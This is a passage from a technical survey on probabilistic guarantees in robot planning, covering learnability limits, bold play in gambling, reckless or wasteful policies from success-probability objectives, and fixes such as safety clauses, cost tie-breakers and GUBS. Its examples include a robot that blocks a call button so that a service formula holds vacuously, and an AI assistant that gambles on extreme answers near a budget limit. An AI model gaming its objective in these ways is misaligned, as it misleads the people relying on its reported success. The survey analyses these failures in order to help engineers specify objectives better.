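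Such caution can make a guarantee too weak to use. Robots move continuously, so planners divide the space into cells and use sets of probabilities to cover the differences within a cell. Gracia and Lahijanian (2026), in *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions*, give the example of an autonomous car whose probability of staying safe lies between 0.90 and 1.0, which they consider insufficient for deployment. Using smaller cells doesn't always tighten the bounds and can even loosen them. For finite-horizon tasks with a known system model, they prove that the bounds from set-valued models of the kind Yu and colleagues use converge to the true probability as the cells shrink, which isn't guaranteed for interval models.

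Zhang and Soudjani estimate the transition probabilities of an unknown continuous system from recorded data, and prove that the error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/(3+d)}$, where $n$ is the number of samples and $d$ the number of dimensions. Halving the error therefore takes 32 times as much data in two dimensions and 512 times as much in six. The result is asymptotic, so it describes how the error shrinks for large $n$ but doesn't guarantee an error bound for any particular data set.

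Guarantees are harder to give when the robot can't see which state it is in. Zhou, Gao and Yu (2026), in *Ensuring Logic in the Fog*, describe two states that look the same to the robot, where the action it needs in the first leads to a dead end in the second. A planner that sees the states could patrol between them forever, but a robot that must act on its observations cannot do so with certainty. With hidden states, even deciding whether some policy has any chance of satisfying a formula that requires this kind of patrol is undecidable. A program can still certify success with probability 1, so Zhou and colleagues add up the probability that the robot is in states from which a known policy is certain to succeed. The sum is a lower bound, and the true probability of success may be much higher.

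### Why more data may not help

For formulas without a deadline, no fixed number of samples guarantees that the computed satisfaction probability is close to the true one, even though more samples bring the estimated model closer to the true model. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proves that an LTL formula is "probably approximately correct" learnable if and only if the first $H$ steps of a run, for some fixed $H$, always determine whether the run satisfies it. Learnable here means that, for any chosen $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, a learner can produce, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a policy whose satisfaction probability is within $\epsilon$ of the best. The number of samples it needs may depend on $\epsilon$, $\delta$ and the size of the MDP, but not on the MDP's unknown probabilities.

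Their counterexample is small. A robot in state $g$ has two buttons. One leads to the goal with probability $p$, the other leads to a dead end with probability $p$, and otherwise nothing happens. The robot doesn't know which button is which. With unlimited time, pressing the right button forever succeeds with probability 1, and pressing the wrong one succeeds with probability 0. Until the robot has seen at least one press do something, it can only guess, and all $N$ test presses do nothing with probability $(1-p)^N$. The number of samples must therefore be at least

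$$N\ge\frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For $\delta=0.05$, this is about 2,300 if $p$ is 0.001 and 2.3 million if $p$ is one in a million. Since nobody knows $p$ in advance, no fixed $N$ is enough.

A deadline removes the difficulty. If the robot has only 100 presses and $p$ is one in a million, the right button succeeds with probability about 0.0001 and the wrong one with probability 0, so confusing them changes the probability of success by only about 0.0001. With unlimited time, an error of one in a million in the model can change that probability from 1 to 0.

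Yang and colleagues also ran several existing learning algorithms on such problems, with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed to find a near-optimal policy with probability 0.9 rose steeply as $p$ fell. This is arguably a worst case, since real robots rarely face a button that works once in a million presses. Algorithms with guarantees exist if an engineer knows that no possible transition has a probability below some bound, such as 0.001, but that knowledge must come from somewhere other than the samples. Another option is a best-effort guarantee, where the program reports whatever $\epsilon$ it has reached, though this can be 1, which guarantees nothing.

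Many learning methods instead make the problem learnable by changing the objective, which then depends on settings such as a discount factor. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) points out that the best policy for the changed objective is guaranteed to be best for the original formula only in a limit that the settings never reach. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, adds that it is unclear in practice how to choose settings that ensure optimality, and that existing methods need very many samples.

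### Reading a reported 0.95

If a planner reports a success probability of 0.95 for the grasping robot, the number may be the last value computed before the program stopped, a proven lower bound for one exact model, or the worst case over a set of models. If the set comes from tests, the report also needs a confidence level, as in "at least 0.95, with 95% confidence". Here 0.95 is a lower bound on the share of runs that succeed under the policy, and 95% is how often the testing procedure produces a correct bound, so raising the confidence level doesn't make the robot succeed more often.

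Both numbers apply only to the situations the model and the tests cover. Suppose the engineers tested the careful grasp on dry objects and measured its probabilities exactly, but in use one object in fifty is wet and always breaks. The robot succeeds with probability 0.98 × 0.968, or about 0.949, and misses the threshold even though every calculation was correct.

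## When does maximizing the probability of success make an agent reckless?

Even a planner that computes the probability of success exactly can choose behavior that most people would call reckless. To see why, it helps to write the objective as an expected utility, the average of the values of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Let every successful run have the value 1 and every other run the value 0. A policy that succeeds with probability $p$ then has the expected utility

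$$p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot 0=p .$$

An agent that maximizes the probability of success therefore acts like a person who cares only whether the task succeeds. Chen, Shepp and colleagues (2005), in *On Optimality of Bold Play for Primitive Casinos*, describe a gambler's goal this way, with a utility of 0 below the target and 1 at or above it. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Autonomous Driving with Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, make the same point about LTL. The satisfaction probability gives each run a weight of 1 or 0, so it ignores how severe a violation is and when it happens, which they warn "may result in illogical and even unsafe behavior".

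Suppose a delivery drone can fly over a river or over a crowded square. The river route succeeds with probability 0.900, and if the drone fails, it turns back with the parcel. The square route succeeds with probability 0.901, but if the drone fails, it falls on the crowd. A drone that maximizes its probability of success will fly over the square, because its objective treats a crash and a safe return as equal failures. On average, this choice gains one delivery per thousand flights and causes 99 crashes into the crowd.

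The drone's choice changes only if turning back and hitting the crowd get different values. Breaking ties in favor of the policy with the mildest failures would work if both routes succeeded with probability 0.900, but a difference of 0.001 is enough to make the rule irrelevant. Penalizing all failures more heavily doesn't help either. If every failure counts −1000 instead of 0, the expected utility becomes $1001p-1000$, which still rises with $p$, so the drone still flies over the square.

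### Bold play

In 1965, Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage worked out how a gambler should play to reach a target when the odds are unfavorable. Siegrist's *How to Gamble If You Must* explains their result with a simple game. The gambler bets repeatedly, wins or loses the amount staked each time, and stops on reaching the target or going broke. In what Dubins and Savage called bold play, the gambler always stakes everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. They proved that when each bet wins with probability below one half, no strategy has a higher probability of reaching the target.

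Take a gambler who has 10 units, wants 20, and wins each bet with probability 18/38, the chance of red on an American roulette wheel. Bold play stakes all 10 units at once and succeeds with probability 18/38, or about 0.474. For a gambler who bets one unit at a time, Siegrist gives the probability of getting from $x$ to $a$ as

$$f(x,a)=\frac{(q/p)^x-1}{(q/p)^a-1},$$

where $p$ is the chance of winning a bet and $q=1-p$. With $x=10$ and $a=20$ this is about 0.259. The gambler can also go home.

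| Strategy | Probability of reaching 20 | Average final fortune | Average number of bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold play | 0.474 | 9.5 | 1 |
| One unit at a time | 0.259 | 5.2 | 92 |
| Walking away | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Small stakes do badly because the casino keeps, on average, 2/38 of every unit staked. A gambler who plays to the end finishes with either 0 or 20 units, so the probability of success is the average final fortune divided by 20. The best way to play to the end is therefore to stake as few units in total as possible. Bold play stakes 10 units, while betting one unit at a time stakes about 92 on average.

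So bold play is also the better of the two ways to gamble financially. The decision to gamble at all looks reckless, since walking away keeps 10 units for certain, but the objective gives those 10 units the same value as bankruptcy.

Bold play looks even worse for a gambler who already has 19 units. The gambler stakes 1 unit, then 2 if that loses, then 4, then 8. The probability of reaching 20 is about 0.937, so the gambler accepts a 6% chance of losing everything to gain one more unit. Siegrist shows that infinitely many other strategies are also optimal, some of which call for smaller stakes at certain fortunes. But every strategy in the family he constructs calls for staking everything when the gambler has exactly half the target.

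### When smaller stakes are better

If the odds favor the gambler, the same objective leads to many very small bets. With a win probability of 20/38, a gambler who has 10 units reaches 20 with probability 0.526 by bold play and 0.741 by betting one unit at a time. With stakes of a tenth of a unit, the probability is about 0.99997, and Siegrist proves that it approaches 1 as the stakes shrink. The objective leads to bold play when the odds are against the gambler because playing longer then makes reaching the target less likely, not because the objective rewards risk itself.

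Bold play can also be suboptimal in an unfavorable casino if the house limits the stakes. Heath, Pruitt and Sudderth (1972), in *Subfair red-and-black with a limit*, found the first examples, and Schweinsberg (2004), in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*, explains why they arise. Suppose the target is 100, the limit is 30 and the gambler has 49. Bold play stakes 30. After a loss the gambler has 19, and three wins in a row bring this to 38, 68 and 98, just short of the target. A stake of 29 leaves 20 after a loss, and three wins then lead to 40, 70 and 100. If wins are rare enough, 29 is the better stake because it avoids the need for a fourth win after a loss.

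Schweinsberg proves that when the limit is an irrational fraction of the target, bold play can be improved on for every win probability below one half. Bold play remains optimal if the limit is one third of the target, one quarter, and so on. These results matter more for the mathematics than for the question of recklessness, since the better strategy in the example only reduces the stake from 30 to 29.

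Chen and colleagues describe a case in which inflation, which raises the target after every bet, makes bold play suboptimal in an unfavorable casino. This is surprising because a rising target seems to be a further reason to hurry. Suppose a winning bet pays $r$ times the stake and the target grows by a fraction $\alpha$ with each bet. Bold play is not optimal if $r>1$ and $1/r<\alpha<r$. For a bet that pays twice the stake, the target has to grow by more than half each time, which is unusually high inflation. For a single number at roulette, which pays 35 times the stake, 3% is enough. With even-money bets, bold play remains optimal.

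### What a deadline does

A deadline can make large bets optimal even when the odds are good. In the favorable casino, a gambler who has 10 units, needs 20, and has time for only one bet must stake all 10, because a smaller stake can't reach the target.

The grasping robot faces a similar choice. With unlimited attempts, the careful grasp is better because it produces 30 successes for every breakage, compared with 16 for the quick one. But if the object has to go on a truck, the robot may have time for only a few attempts. *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes* (2019) notes that backward induction finds an optimal policy for any finite horizon, and that this policy needs no randomness. Backward induction solves the last attempt first and then works back.

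For this robot, the calculation is the same as value iteration, with one round for each attempt left. With one, two or three attempts left, the quick grasp is best, and the success probabilities are 0.80, 0.92 and 0.938. With four or more left, the careful grasp is best.

When the robot switches from the careful grasp to the quick one, the chance of breaking the object on each attempt rises from 0.01 to 0.05, although the object is as fragile as before. In the following example, the robot has three attempts in total.

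| Policy | Held | Not held, but intact | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick grasp each time | 0.938 | 0.003 | 0.059 |
| Careful grasp each time | 0.650 | 0.329 | 0.022 |

An intact object that misses the truck can go on the next one, unlike a broken object. The objective gives both outcomes the value 0, so only the first column affects the choice, and the quick grasp has the higher value there.

Whether the hurry is reckless depends on how bad it would be to break the object. Let holding it be worth 1, missing the truck 0, and breaking it $-c$. On the last attempt, the quick grasp is then worth $0.80-0.05c$ and the careful one $0.30-0.01c$. The quick grasp is better as long as breakage is less than 12.5 times as bad as success is good. Between 12.5 and 30 the careful grasp is better, and above 30 the robot should leave the object alone. A robot that maximizes the probability of success chooses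 the quick grasp whatever the value of $c$, which is reasonable for a coffee mug, even to a person who cares about the mug, but reckless for a flask of something poisonous.

A threshold can have the same effect as maximization. To satisfy $P_{\ge 0.95}[\mathrm{F}^{\le k}\ held]$, a robot that only uses the careful grasp needs 11 attempts, while one that switches to the quick grasp near the end needs 5. An engineer who sets a deadline of 5 attempts therefore rules out using only the careful grasp.

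*Controlling a Process to a Goal in Finite Time* proves a general result about such problems in continuous time. A player's position drifts at an average rate μ and fluctuates randomly with intensity σ. The player chooses both at every moment and wants to reach 1 before time runs out. If one choice makes both σ and $\mu/\sigma^2$ as large as possible, that choice is optimal under some regularity conditions.

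In an unfavorable casino, larger stakes both increase the fluctuations and reduce the average loss per unit of variance, so bold play is optimal when playing time is limited. In a favorable casino the two aims conflict, because small stakes give a higher $\mu/\sigma^2$ and large stakes a higher σ. The theorem then doesn't determine which stake is best. The grasping robot's choice has the same form, although the robot isn't a continuous process. The careful grasp has better odds, but the quick grasp succeeds or fails sooner, so the best choice depends on how much time is left.

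*On Optimality of Bold Play for Discounted Dubins-Savage Gambling Problems* (2007) proves that, for separate bets with limited playing time, bold play is optimal in an unfavorable casino if the chance of winning is at most one half and a win pays no more than the stake. The paper also shows that this condition is necessary, so bold play can't be relied on for long shots that pay more than the stake when time is limited.

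### When failure ends the run

An agent can ignore how severe a failure is even if its designers never ask it to maximize a probability. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that maximize total reward but have to stop when their budget reaches zero. If a loss exceeds the remaining budget, the agent loses only that budget, much as the owners of a limited company can lose no more than they invested.

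Their example is an AI assistant whose budget is the user's accumulated satisfaction. A satisfied user adds 10, a neutral one adds 1, a dissatisfied one costs 20 and a very dissatisfied one costs 100. The assistant has three options:

- It can ask for more detail, which always leaves the user neutral.
- It can give a moderate answer, which satisfies the user with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the user dissatisfied.
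- It can give an extreme answer, which satisfies the user with probability 0.95 and otherwise leaves the user very dissatisfied.

The average rewards are 1, 7 and 4.5, so the moderate answer is best. If only one answer remains and the budget is 10, however, the assistant loses 10 for either kind of dissatisfaction. The averages become 1, 8 and 9, making the extreme answer best. Raising the penalty for a very dissatisfied user from 100 to 1,000 doesn't change this, because the assistant still loses only 10. A larger reward for the neutral outcome can work, since the extreme answer never leads to that outcome. If every available action might produce the bad outcome, no change to the rewards is certain to prevent it.

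Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that agents close to the end of the horizon, with small enough budgets, choose actions by their good outcomes and disregard how bad the bad ones are. When the horizon is long, an agent with a small budget puts survival first, because ending the run would forfeit many future rewards. An agent with a large enough budget chooses the action with the highest average reward. The deadline matters here much as it does for the grasping robot. The proofs assume a single resource, known probabilities and perfect optimization, so a real assistant might respond only partly to the incentive they describe.

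### Go programs that only had to win

Programs that play the board game Go have been trained on a two-valued objective, a win or a loss. Players score points for territory, but a win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty. AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, estimated its probability of winning and ignored the margin. It lost only the fourth game. A commentator quoted in Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* called Lee's move 78 in that game brilliant and said it decided the result.

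In *Wishful Thinking*, a post written on the day of that game, the Go programmer Kierulf (2016) says that once AlphaGo was behind, it played moves that made no sense. Moves 87 and 161, for example, were threats that Lee could easily refute. Such moves lost points or threw away later opportunities.

Bold play in Dubins and Savage's sense raises the chance of winning. AlphaGo's hopeless threats did not, although they resemble the desperate gambling of a player who is behind. Kierulf blames the search procedure as well as the objective. AlphaGo averaged the results of many possible continuations, including some in which the opponent ignored the threat, so a hopeless threat appeared to have some chance of working.

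Baudiš (2011) had already reported "unstable and unreasonable results" from this kind of search in positions of extreme advantage or disadvantage, and attributed them to a low signal-to-noise ratio. The model of Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, shows where the signal goes. They write the probability of winning with $x$ bonus points as

$$\sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\alpha+x)}},$$

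where α is the expected lead in points and β measures how certain that lead is. Take β = 1. In an even game, a mistake that costs three points lowers the probability of winning from 0.5 to 0.047. For a player ten points ahead, the same mistake lowers it from 0.99995 to 0.9991, and for a player ten points behind, from 0.00005 to nearly zero. With differences this small, errors in the estimates can decide which move the program plays.

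The same indifference made AlphaGo look relaxed when it was winning. Okun reported from the Future of Go summit in Wuzhen that it tended to play slowly when ahead, which let Ke Jie, then the world's leading player, get to within half a point.

Programmers responded by changing their programs' goals. One method, which Baudiš tested and Kierulf used in his program, adjusts the score internally so that a lopsided game looks even and good moves again make a visible difference. Morandin and colleagues trained their program SAI to estimate the lead as well as the chance of winning, so that it could aim for a higher score. People who checked the games found that SAI made fewer suboptimal moves than Leela Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaGo's method.

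*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes KataGo, a program that adds a bonus for the score to the value of the result. A win counts 1 and a loss −1, and for most of the main training run the bonus could range from −0.4 to 0.4. Any certain win is therefore worth more than any certain loss, but a narrow loss is worth more than a heavy one.

### When boldness is right

Chen and colleagues open their paper with a Mr. G, who owes a loan shark $100,000 and will be killed at dawn unless he repays it in full. He has $20,000 and nobody will lend him more, but the loan shark owns a casino. If he doesn't gamble, he will be killed. Suppose each bet pays even money and wins with probability 18/38, and the debt doesn't grow. Bold play, which means betting everything he has or just enough to reach $100,000, saves his life with probability 0.17. If he bets $1,000 at a time, the probability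 is about 0.0002.

For Mr. G, 0 and 1 are the right values for failure and success, so calling bold play reckless would be bad advice. The same is true, though less dramatically, of a Go player in a tournament that counts only wins. One can therefore reply to the charge of recklessness that maximization correctly pursues the stated objective, and that the fault lies in how success and failure were defined. If a crash is worse than a late parcel, the specification should reflect that.

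The reply is correct, but it implies that a success probability alone is a complete objective only for tasks like Mr. G's, where no failure is worse than another. Few robot tasks are like that, since the robot can usually stop and leave things as they are. The practical question is whether an engineer can account for the differences between failures by adding safety clauses to the formula.

### Adding safety clauses

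The simplest fix is to add a safety clause to the goal. For the grasping robot, this gives $\mathrm{F}\ held\wedge\mathrm{G}\,\neg broken$, "eventually hold the object and never break it". The clause has no effect in that model, because the robot can never hold an object it has broken and a run ends once the object is held. The same runs therefore satisfy the formula with or without the clause, and the robot still switches to the quick grasp when three attempts remain.

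The clause can help in other cases. Suppose a robot must cross a busy hall by a deadline and can wait for gaps, edge through the crowd or push through it.

| Policy | On time, no collision | On time, with a collision | Late, no collision | Late, with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for gaps | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Edge through | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Push through | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0 |

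If the formula requires only arrival on time, pushing through is best, with a 0.99 probability of success. If "and never collide" is added, only the first column counts as success, so edging through is best, at 0.93. This reduces the probability of a collision from 0.19 to 0.05. But the robot still accepts a 0.05 chance of hitting somebody to be late less often, because the formula treats a collision and a late arrival as equally bad.

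A joint formula also provides no basis for choosing between actions once a run has violated it. After the first collision, every continuation has the value 0, including one with a second collision. Sometimes every option has the value 0 from the start. In one of Qi and colleagues' simulated driving tests, a construction zone blocks the lane, and the car can reach its target only by driving through the zone, over the sidewalk or in the opposite lane. The rules forbid all three, so the satisfaction probability is 0 whatever the car does. Qi and colleagues gave the violations penalties of 5, 3 and 1, and the car used the opposite lane.

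A separate limit on collisions works better, as the limit on falls did for the delivery robot. With $P_{\le 0.001}[\mathrm{F}\ collision]$, the robot in the hall has to wait for gaps. A separate limit also works for the grasping robot, but it lowers the probability of success. If the robot has three attempts and may break the object with probability at most 0.022, it has to use the careful grasp almost every time, and its best probability of success falls from 0.938 to about 0.65. The engineer can at least see this drop and decide whether to accept it.

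However, limiting the risk of each action can still allow a high total risk. *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (2019) uses safety as a filter on actions. For each action, the program computes the probability of satisfying an LTL formula if the car takes that action and then follows the safest policy. The car may choose only among actions for which this probability exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and a hasty maneuver causes a crash with probability 0.04, but if the car doesn't crash, it could then drive on in complete safety. The maneuver passes the filter with 0.96 each time, but a car that performs it 20 times avoids a crash with probability only $0.96^{20}$, or about 0.44.

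Choosing the limit is also difficult. Qi and colleagues gave hitting a pedestrian a cost of 8 and limited the expected discounted cost of violations. With limits of 0.1, 1 and 5, the simulated car stopped before the crosswalk, but closer to it as the limit rose. With a limit of 10 it drove into the pedestrian, since that limit permits even a certain collision at a cost of 8. In more complex traffic no single limit worked, because a strict one left the car without any permitted policy in risky situations and a loose one made it too aggressive in ordinary ones. They replaced the single limit with a soft limit, which the car is penalized for exceeding, and a hard limit, which it may not exceed.

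Even a well-chosen limit on collisions treats a gentle bump and a fatal crash the same, because both make *collision* true. If the car can no longer avoid hitting something, the formula gives it no reason to brake. Separate labels for slow and fast collisions, each with its own limit, would give it a reason, but only while braking could still bring the car below the speed that divides them.

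## Why can maximizing the probability of success produce wasteful or pointless behavior?

Even when all failures are equally bad, maximizing the probability of success can produce wasteful or pointless behavior, because the two-valued utility of the previous section also ignores a run's cost, its length and how the formula came to be true.

### Any cost for any gain

In planning, the MAXPROB rule selects the policy with the highest probability of reaching the goal. Freire and Delgado (2017), in *GUBS*, illustrate its flaw with a person who wants to cross a river that has a fatal waterfall downstream and a bridge 10,000 meters upstream. The person can walk any distance upstream and then swim, or walk all the way and use the bridge. Each stroke moves the swimmer one cell across with probability 0.8 and otherwise one cell closer to the waterfall. Crossing by the bridge succeeds with probability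 1, so MAXPROB always selects the full walk to the bridge.

Suppose the river is five strokes wide, a cell is one meter and the person starts level with the waterfall. If the person walks 10 meters before swimming, the probability of drowning is about 1 in 22,000. After 20 meters, it is about 5 in 100 billion. Walking the remaining 9,980 meters to the bridge only removes that last risk. Someone who fears drowning might still prefer the bridge, but MAXPROB would select it even if it were 10,000 kilometers away. It would also select the bridge if the model's 0.8 were slightly wrong, or if the road there carried a tiny risk missing from the model.

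Freire and Delgado prove that for any cost $L$, however large, and any probability $\delta$, however small, there is an MDP with two policies whose success probabilities differ by less than $\delta$ and whose expected costs differ by more than $L$. MAXPROB selects the policy with the higher expected cost. The proof needs only two actions. One always succeeds and costs more than $L+1$, while the other costs 1 and succeeds with a probability between $1-\delta$ and 1.

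The theorem establishes only that such problems exist, but they arise in ordinary situations. An agent faces one whenever it can slightly raise its probability of success by starting earlier, driving more slowly or checking again. *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithm for SSPs Under the GUBS Criterion*, by Crispino, Freire and Delgado, gives the example of a person at home at 11 AM who has to be at the airport by 11 PM. Leaving now succeeds with probability 0.999 and leaving in two hours with probability 0.998, so MAXPROB selects leaving now.

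### Waiting forever

The formula $\mathrm{F}\ goal$ sets no deadline, so a delay does not count against an agent as long as it can still reach the goal. The agent can therefore know the correct value of every state, always take an action with the highest value, and still wait forever.

Suppose the grasping robot can also wait. The careful grasp still has the value 0.968. Waiting has the same value, because it leaves the object intact and the robot can still grasp it carefully later. If the robot breaks this tie in favor of waiting, it faces the same tie a moment later and waits again, so it never grasps the object and its actual probability of success is 0.

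When only the probability of success counts, waiting a million steps and then grasping carefully is optimal, and so is waiting a billion. Only waiting forever fails, and the values of the individual actions don't show the difference. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, rely on an algorithm that looks for such traps. It computes values until they stop changing, graphs all the actions that look best, and checks whether the agent could circulate in part of that graph without ever reaching the goal. If so, it removes the trap and continues.

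A success probability of one guarantees that a policy reaches the goal eventually, but not that it does so soon. A robot can wait a year before grasping and still succeed with probability one. Adding a deadline to the formula prevents this delay but, as described earlier, makes the robot switch to the riskier grasp when time runs short.

### Nothing left to gain

Once a run has violated the formula for good, the objective no longer depends on what the robot does, as with the robot in the hall after its first collision. If the grasping robot has broken a glass flask, stopping, calling for help and driving back and forth over the pieces are all equally good under the objective. The same is true after a success. Once the robot has delivered a parcel, $\mathrm{F}\ delivered$ is true of the run whatever comes next, so parking in a fire exit does not lower the objective.

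The tie can also exist from the start, as it did for Qi and colleagues' car at the construction zone. Planners that demand a guarantee instead of a high probability have a more extreme version of the same problem. If they can't guarantee the whole specification, they report that it is unrealizable and return no policy.

### Success with nothing done

"Every request is eventually served" is one of the standard examples of an LTL formula:

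$$\mathrm{G}\,(request \Rightarrow \mathrm{F}\ served).$$

A formula requiring that every request lead to service is also true of any run without requests. Suppose an office robot gets 20 requests a day and serves each with probability 0.99, independently of the others. It serves all of them with probability $0.99^{20}$, or about 0.82. If it can park where it stops anyone from pressing the call button, the formula is true with probability 1, so a planner that maximizes the probability of satisfying the formula will block the button.

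Logicians call it vacuous satisfaction when the formula holds only because no request arrives. This can inflate a robot's score even if the robot does nothing to prevent requests. Suppose a night-shift robot satisfies the formula with probability 0.97, but no requests arrive on 90% of nights. In 100 nights, about 10 have requests, and the robot serves every request on only about 7 of those 10. Engineers can detect this by also computing the probability of $\mathrm{G}\,\neg request$, here 0.90, and comparing the two.

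Preventing the robot from blocking the request button is harder. If we add "and there is eventually a request", the robot can satisfy that by pressing the button itself. A more promising approach is to separate what the agent controls from what its environment controls, as *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (Cao, Schewe and colleagues, 2026) does in its models. If the environment controls requests and the agent can't influence them, the agent can't prevent them in the model. A real robot may still be able to stand in front of the button. If the model leaves that out, the planner won't look for the trick, though a robot that learns by trial and error might find it. A separate limit on the probability of blocking the button also works, but only if the engineer thinks to add it.

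### Cost as a tie-breaker

The smallest fix is to maximize the probability of success first, then use cost to choose among the policies that tie. Kolobov and colleagues call this class of problems iSSPUDE, meaning a shortest-path problem with unavoidable dead ends and an infinite penalty for entering one. In their example, climbing Everest, every plan carries some risk of death. If death has an infinite cost, every plan has an infinite expected cost, so expected cost can't be used to compare them. They therefore maximize the probability of reaching the summit, then minimize the expected cost of the climbs that reach it.

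(They equate maximizing the chance of the summit with minimizing the chance of a fatal accident. The two coincide only if every climb that misses the summit is fatal. Real climbers can turn back.)

A related criterion, minimum cost given maximum probability, also counts the costs that failed runs accumulate before reaching a dead end, which can change which policy is chosen. Suppose two policies both succeed with probability 0.9. The first has a cost of 10 when it succeeds and 100 when it fails, and the second has a cost of 12 when it succeeds and 1 when it fails. Counting only successful runs favors the first policy. Counting all runs favors the second, because its average cost is 10.9 and the first policy's is 19.

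If every step has a positive cost, either version prevents endless waiting and gets the parcel robot to the door without a year's delay. Neither helps the person at the river, because the bridge and the swim differ in probability of success by 5 in 100 billion, and that difference settles the choice without regard to cost. iSSPUDE also doesn't help after a failure, because Kolobov and colleagues define the cost as zero wherever the goal cannot be reached, so all policies still tie there.

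Criteria other than cost can also break ties between policies with the same probability of success. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (Grover, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone with two routes that both reach the target with probability 1 in the model, though one passes close to some trees. The paper ranks policies that meet a required probability of success by how many unmodeled disturbances, such as gusts of wind, it takes to push that probability below the requirement. This ranking favors the route farther from the trees, which is probably the one the drone's owner wanted.

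### A price for giving up

A large saving can outweigh a small drop in the probability of success only if cost and failure are measured on the same scale. The obvious way to do this is to assign a finite penalty $D$ to failure. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of a person who remembers only on the day that they have a ticket for a concert in another city. A private jet would almost certainly get them there in time. A regular flight with a layover is far cheaper, but they may miss the connection. Since missing the concert costs only the price of the ticket, a sensible person takes the regular flight.

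Charging $D$ on arrival in a dead end can make a state with a small chance of success worse than one with none. Suppose $D$ is 100 and a state's only action costs 1.01, reaches the goal with probability 0.01 and otherwise leads to a dead end. The expected cost from that state is 1.01 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.01, which exceeds the 100 charged for a dead end. Kolobov and colleagues avoid this paradox by letting the agent give up in any state at a cost of $D$, which caps the expected cost at $D$ everywhere.

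The penalty $D$ for failure determines how much extra cost the agent will accept for a higher probability of success. Suppose one action succeeds with probability 0.5 at a cost of 1, and another always succeeds at a cost of 3. The second action costs 2 more and raises the probability of success by 0.5, so the two tie at $D=4$. The agent chooses the first action when $D$ is below 4 and the second when $D$ is above 4.

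For any problem, a large enough penalty leads to the same choices as iSSPUDE. Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled way to find such a penalty, though they say it is usually easy to guess. In their tests on two sets of benchmark problems, a penalty of 500 was always enough, and solving the penalty version was at least ten times faster than solving iSSPUDE.

Discounting is another option that needs no explicit penalty. If a dead end costs 1 per step forever and each step counts γ times as much as the one before, the total is finite, $1/(1-\gamma)$. But this total depends on γ, which engineers often choose for other reasons. Crispino (2023), in *Compromissos arbitrários entre custo e probabilidade à meta e algoritmo de busca*, proves that for any γ below 1 there are problems in which the agent prefers a policy that never reaches the goal. With γ = 0.99, a dead end costs 100 in total.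 If the only action that leads to the goal costs 1,000, the agent chooses the dead end, even if the costlier action is certain to succeed.

Another option is to discount the reward for reaching the goal, which discourages waiting but can also change the policy in other ways. If the grasping robot's reward shrinks by 1% per attempt, the careful grasp is worth 0.937 and the quick one 0.930, so the robot still grasps carefully. At 5% per attempt, the values are 0.827 and 0.886, so the robot switches to the quick grasp. This lowers its undiscounted probability of success from 0.968 to 0.941, below the threshold of 0.95.

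### Satisfying as many formulas as possible

When no policy can satisfy every formula in a specification, an agent can still satisfy some of them. Cao and colleagues study this case for LTLf, a version of LTL for runs that end (finite traces). Their models contain no probabilities. The environment may do anything, and the agent's guarantee must hold even against the environment's worst behavior.

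In their example, a robot should visit five rooms. One path leads to Room 1 for certain. The other leads to a switch outside the robot's control, after which the robot can visit either Rooms 2 and 3 or Rooms 4 and 5. If the robot must commit in advance to a fixed set of rooms, it can guarantee only Room 1. If only the number of rooms counts, it should go to the switch, which guarantees two rooms. Cao and colleagues also have the robot recalculate as it goes. After reaching Room 2, it might find a way to Rooms 4 and 5, for a total of three. A robot that aims only to meet its original guarantee of two rooms has no reason to take that route.

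They tested the methods on 1,145 specifications for which an ordinary planner would have returned nothing. Each method solved between 1,005 and 1,060 of them within five minutes per specification. In only 16 cases, counting formulas run by run guaranteed a higher value than committing to a fixed set, so the distinction in the five-room example seems to matter rarely, at least on these benchmarks.

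Weighting the formulas breaks ties, because a robot that can no longer satisfy one formula still has a reason to satisfy the others. But someone has to set the weights, and several minor rules can together outweigh an important one. Suppose "no collision" has weight 1, and punctuality, tidiness and quiet each have weight 0.4. Any two of the minor rules weigh less than "no collision", but all three weigh 1.2, so the robot will accept a collision to satisfy them. An engineer who adds a seemingly harmless fourth rule to a specification that worked may therefore make it unsafe.

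### GUBS

Freire and Delgado wanted a criterion that would trade cost against probability but still treat the goal as special. They named it GUBS, for Goals with Utility-Based Semantics. It gives a run with total cost $C$ the utility

$$U = u(C) + K\cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{goal reached}],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the run reaches the goal and 0 otherwise, and the agent maximizes the expected value of $U$. The function $u$ strictly decreases as cost rises and stays between two limits, $U_{\min}$ and $U_{\max}$. The constant $K$ is the bonus for success.

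Goals take priority if

$$K > U_{\max}-U_{\min}.$$

Even the most wasteful success is then worth at least $U_{\min}+K$, which exceeds $U_{\max}$, the most any failure could be worth. This condition is strong because it makes any run that reaches the goal better than any run that doesn't. The person with the concert ticket would reject it.

The condition ranks single runs, however, and a policy is a gamble over runs. Let policy A succeed with probability $p$ and policy B with a lower probability $p'$. At worst, A has the value $U_{\min}+Kp$. At best, B's successes cost nothing, which gives it $U_{\min}+p'(U_{\max}-U_{\min}+K)$. So B can be better only if

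$$\frac{p'}{p} > \frac{K}{U_{\max}-U_{\min}+K}.$$

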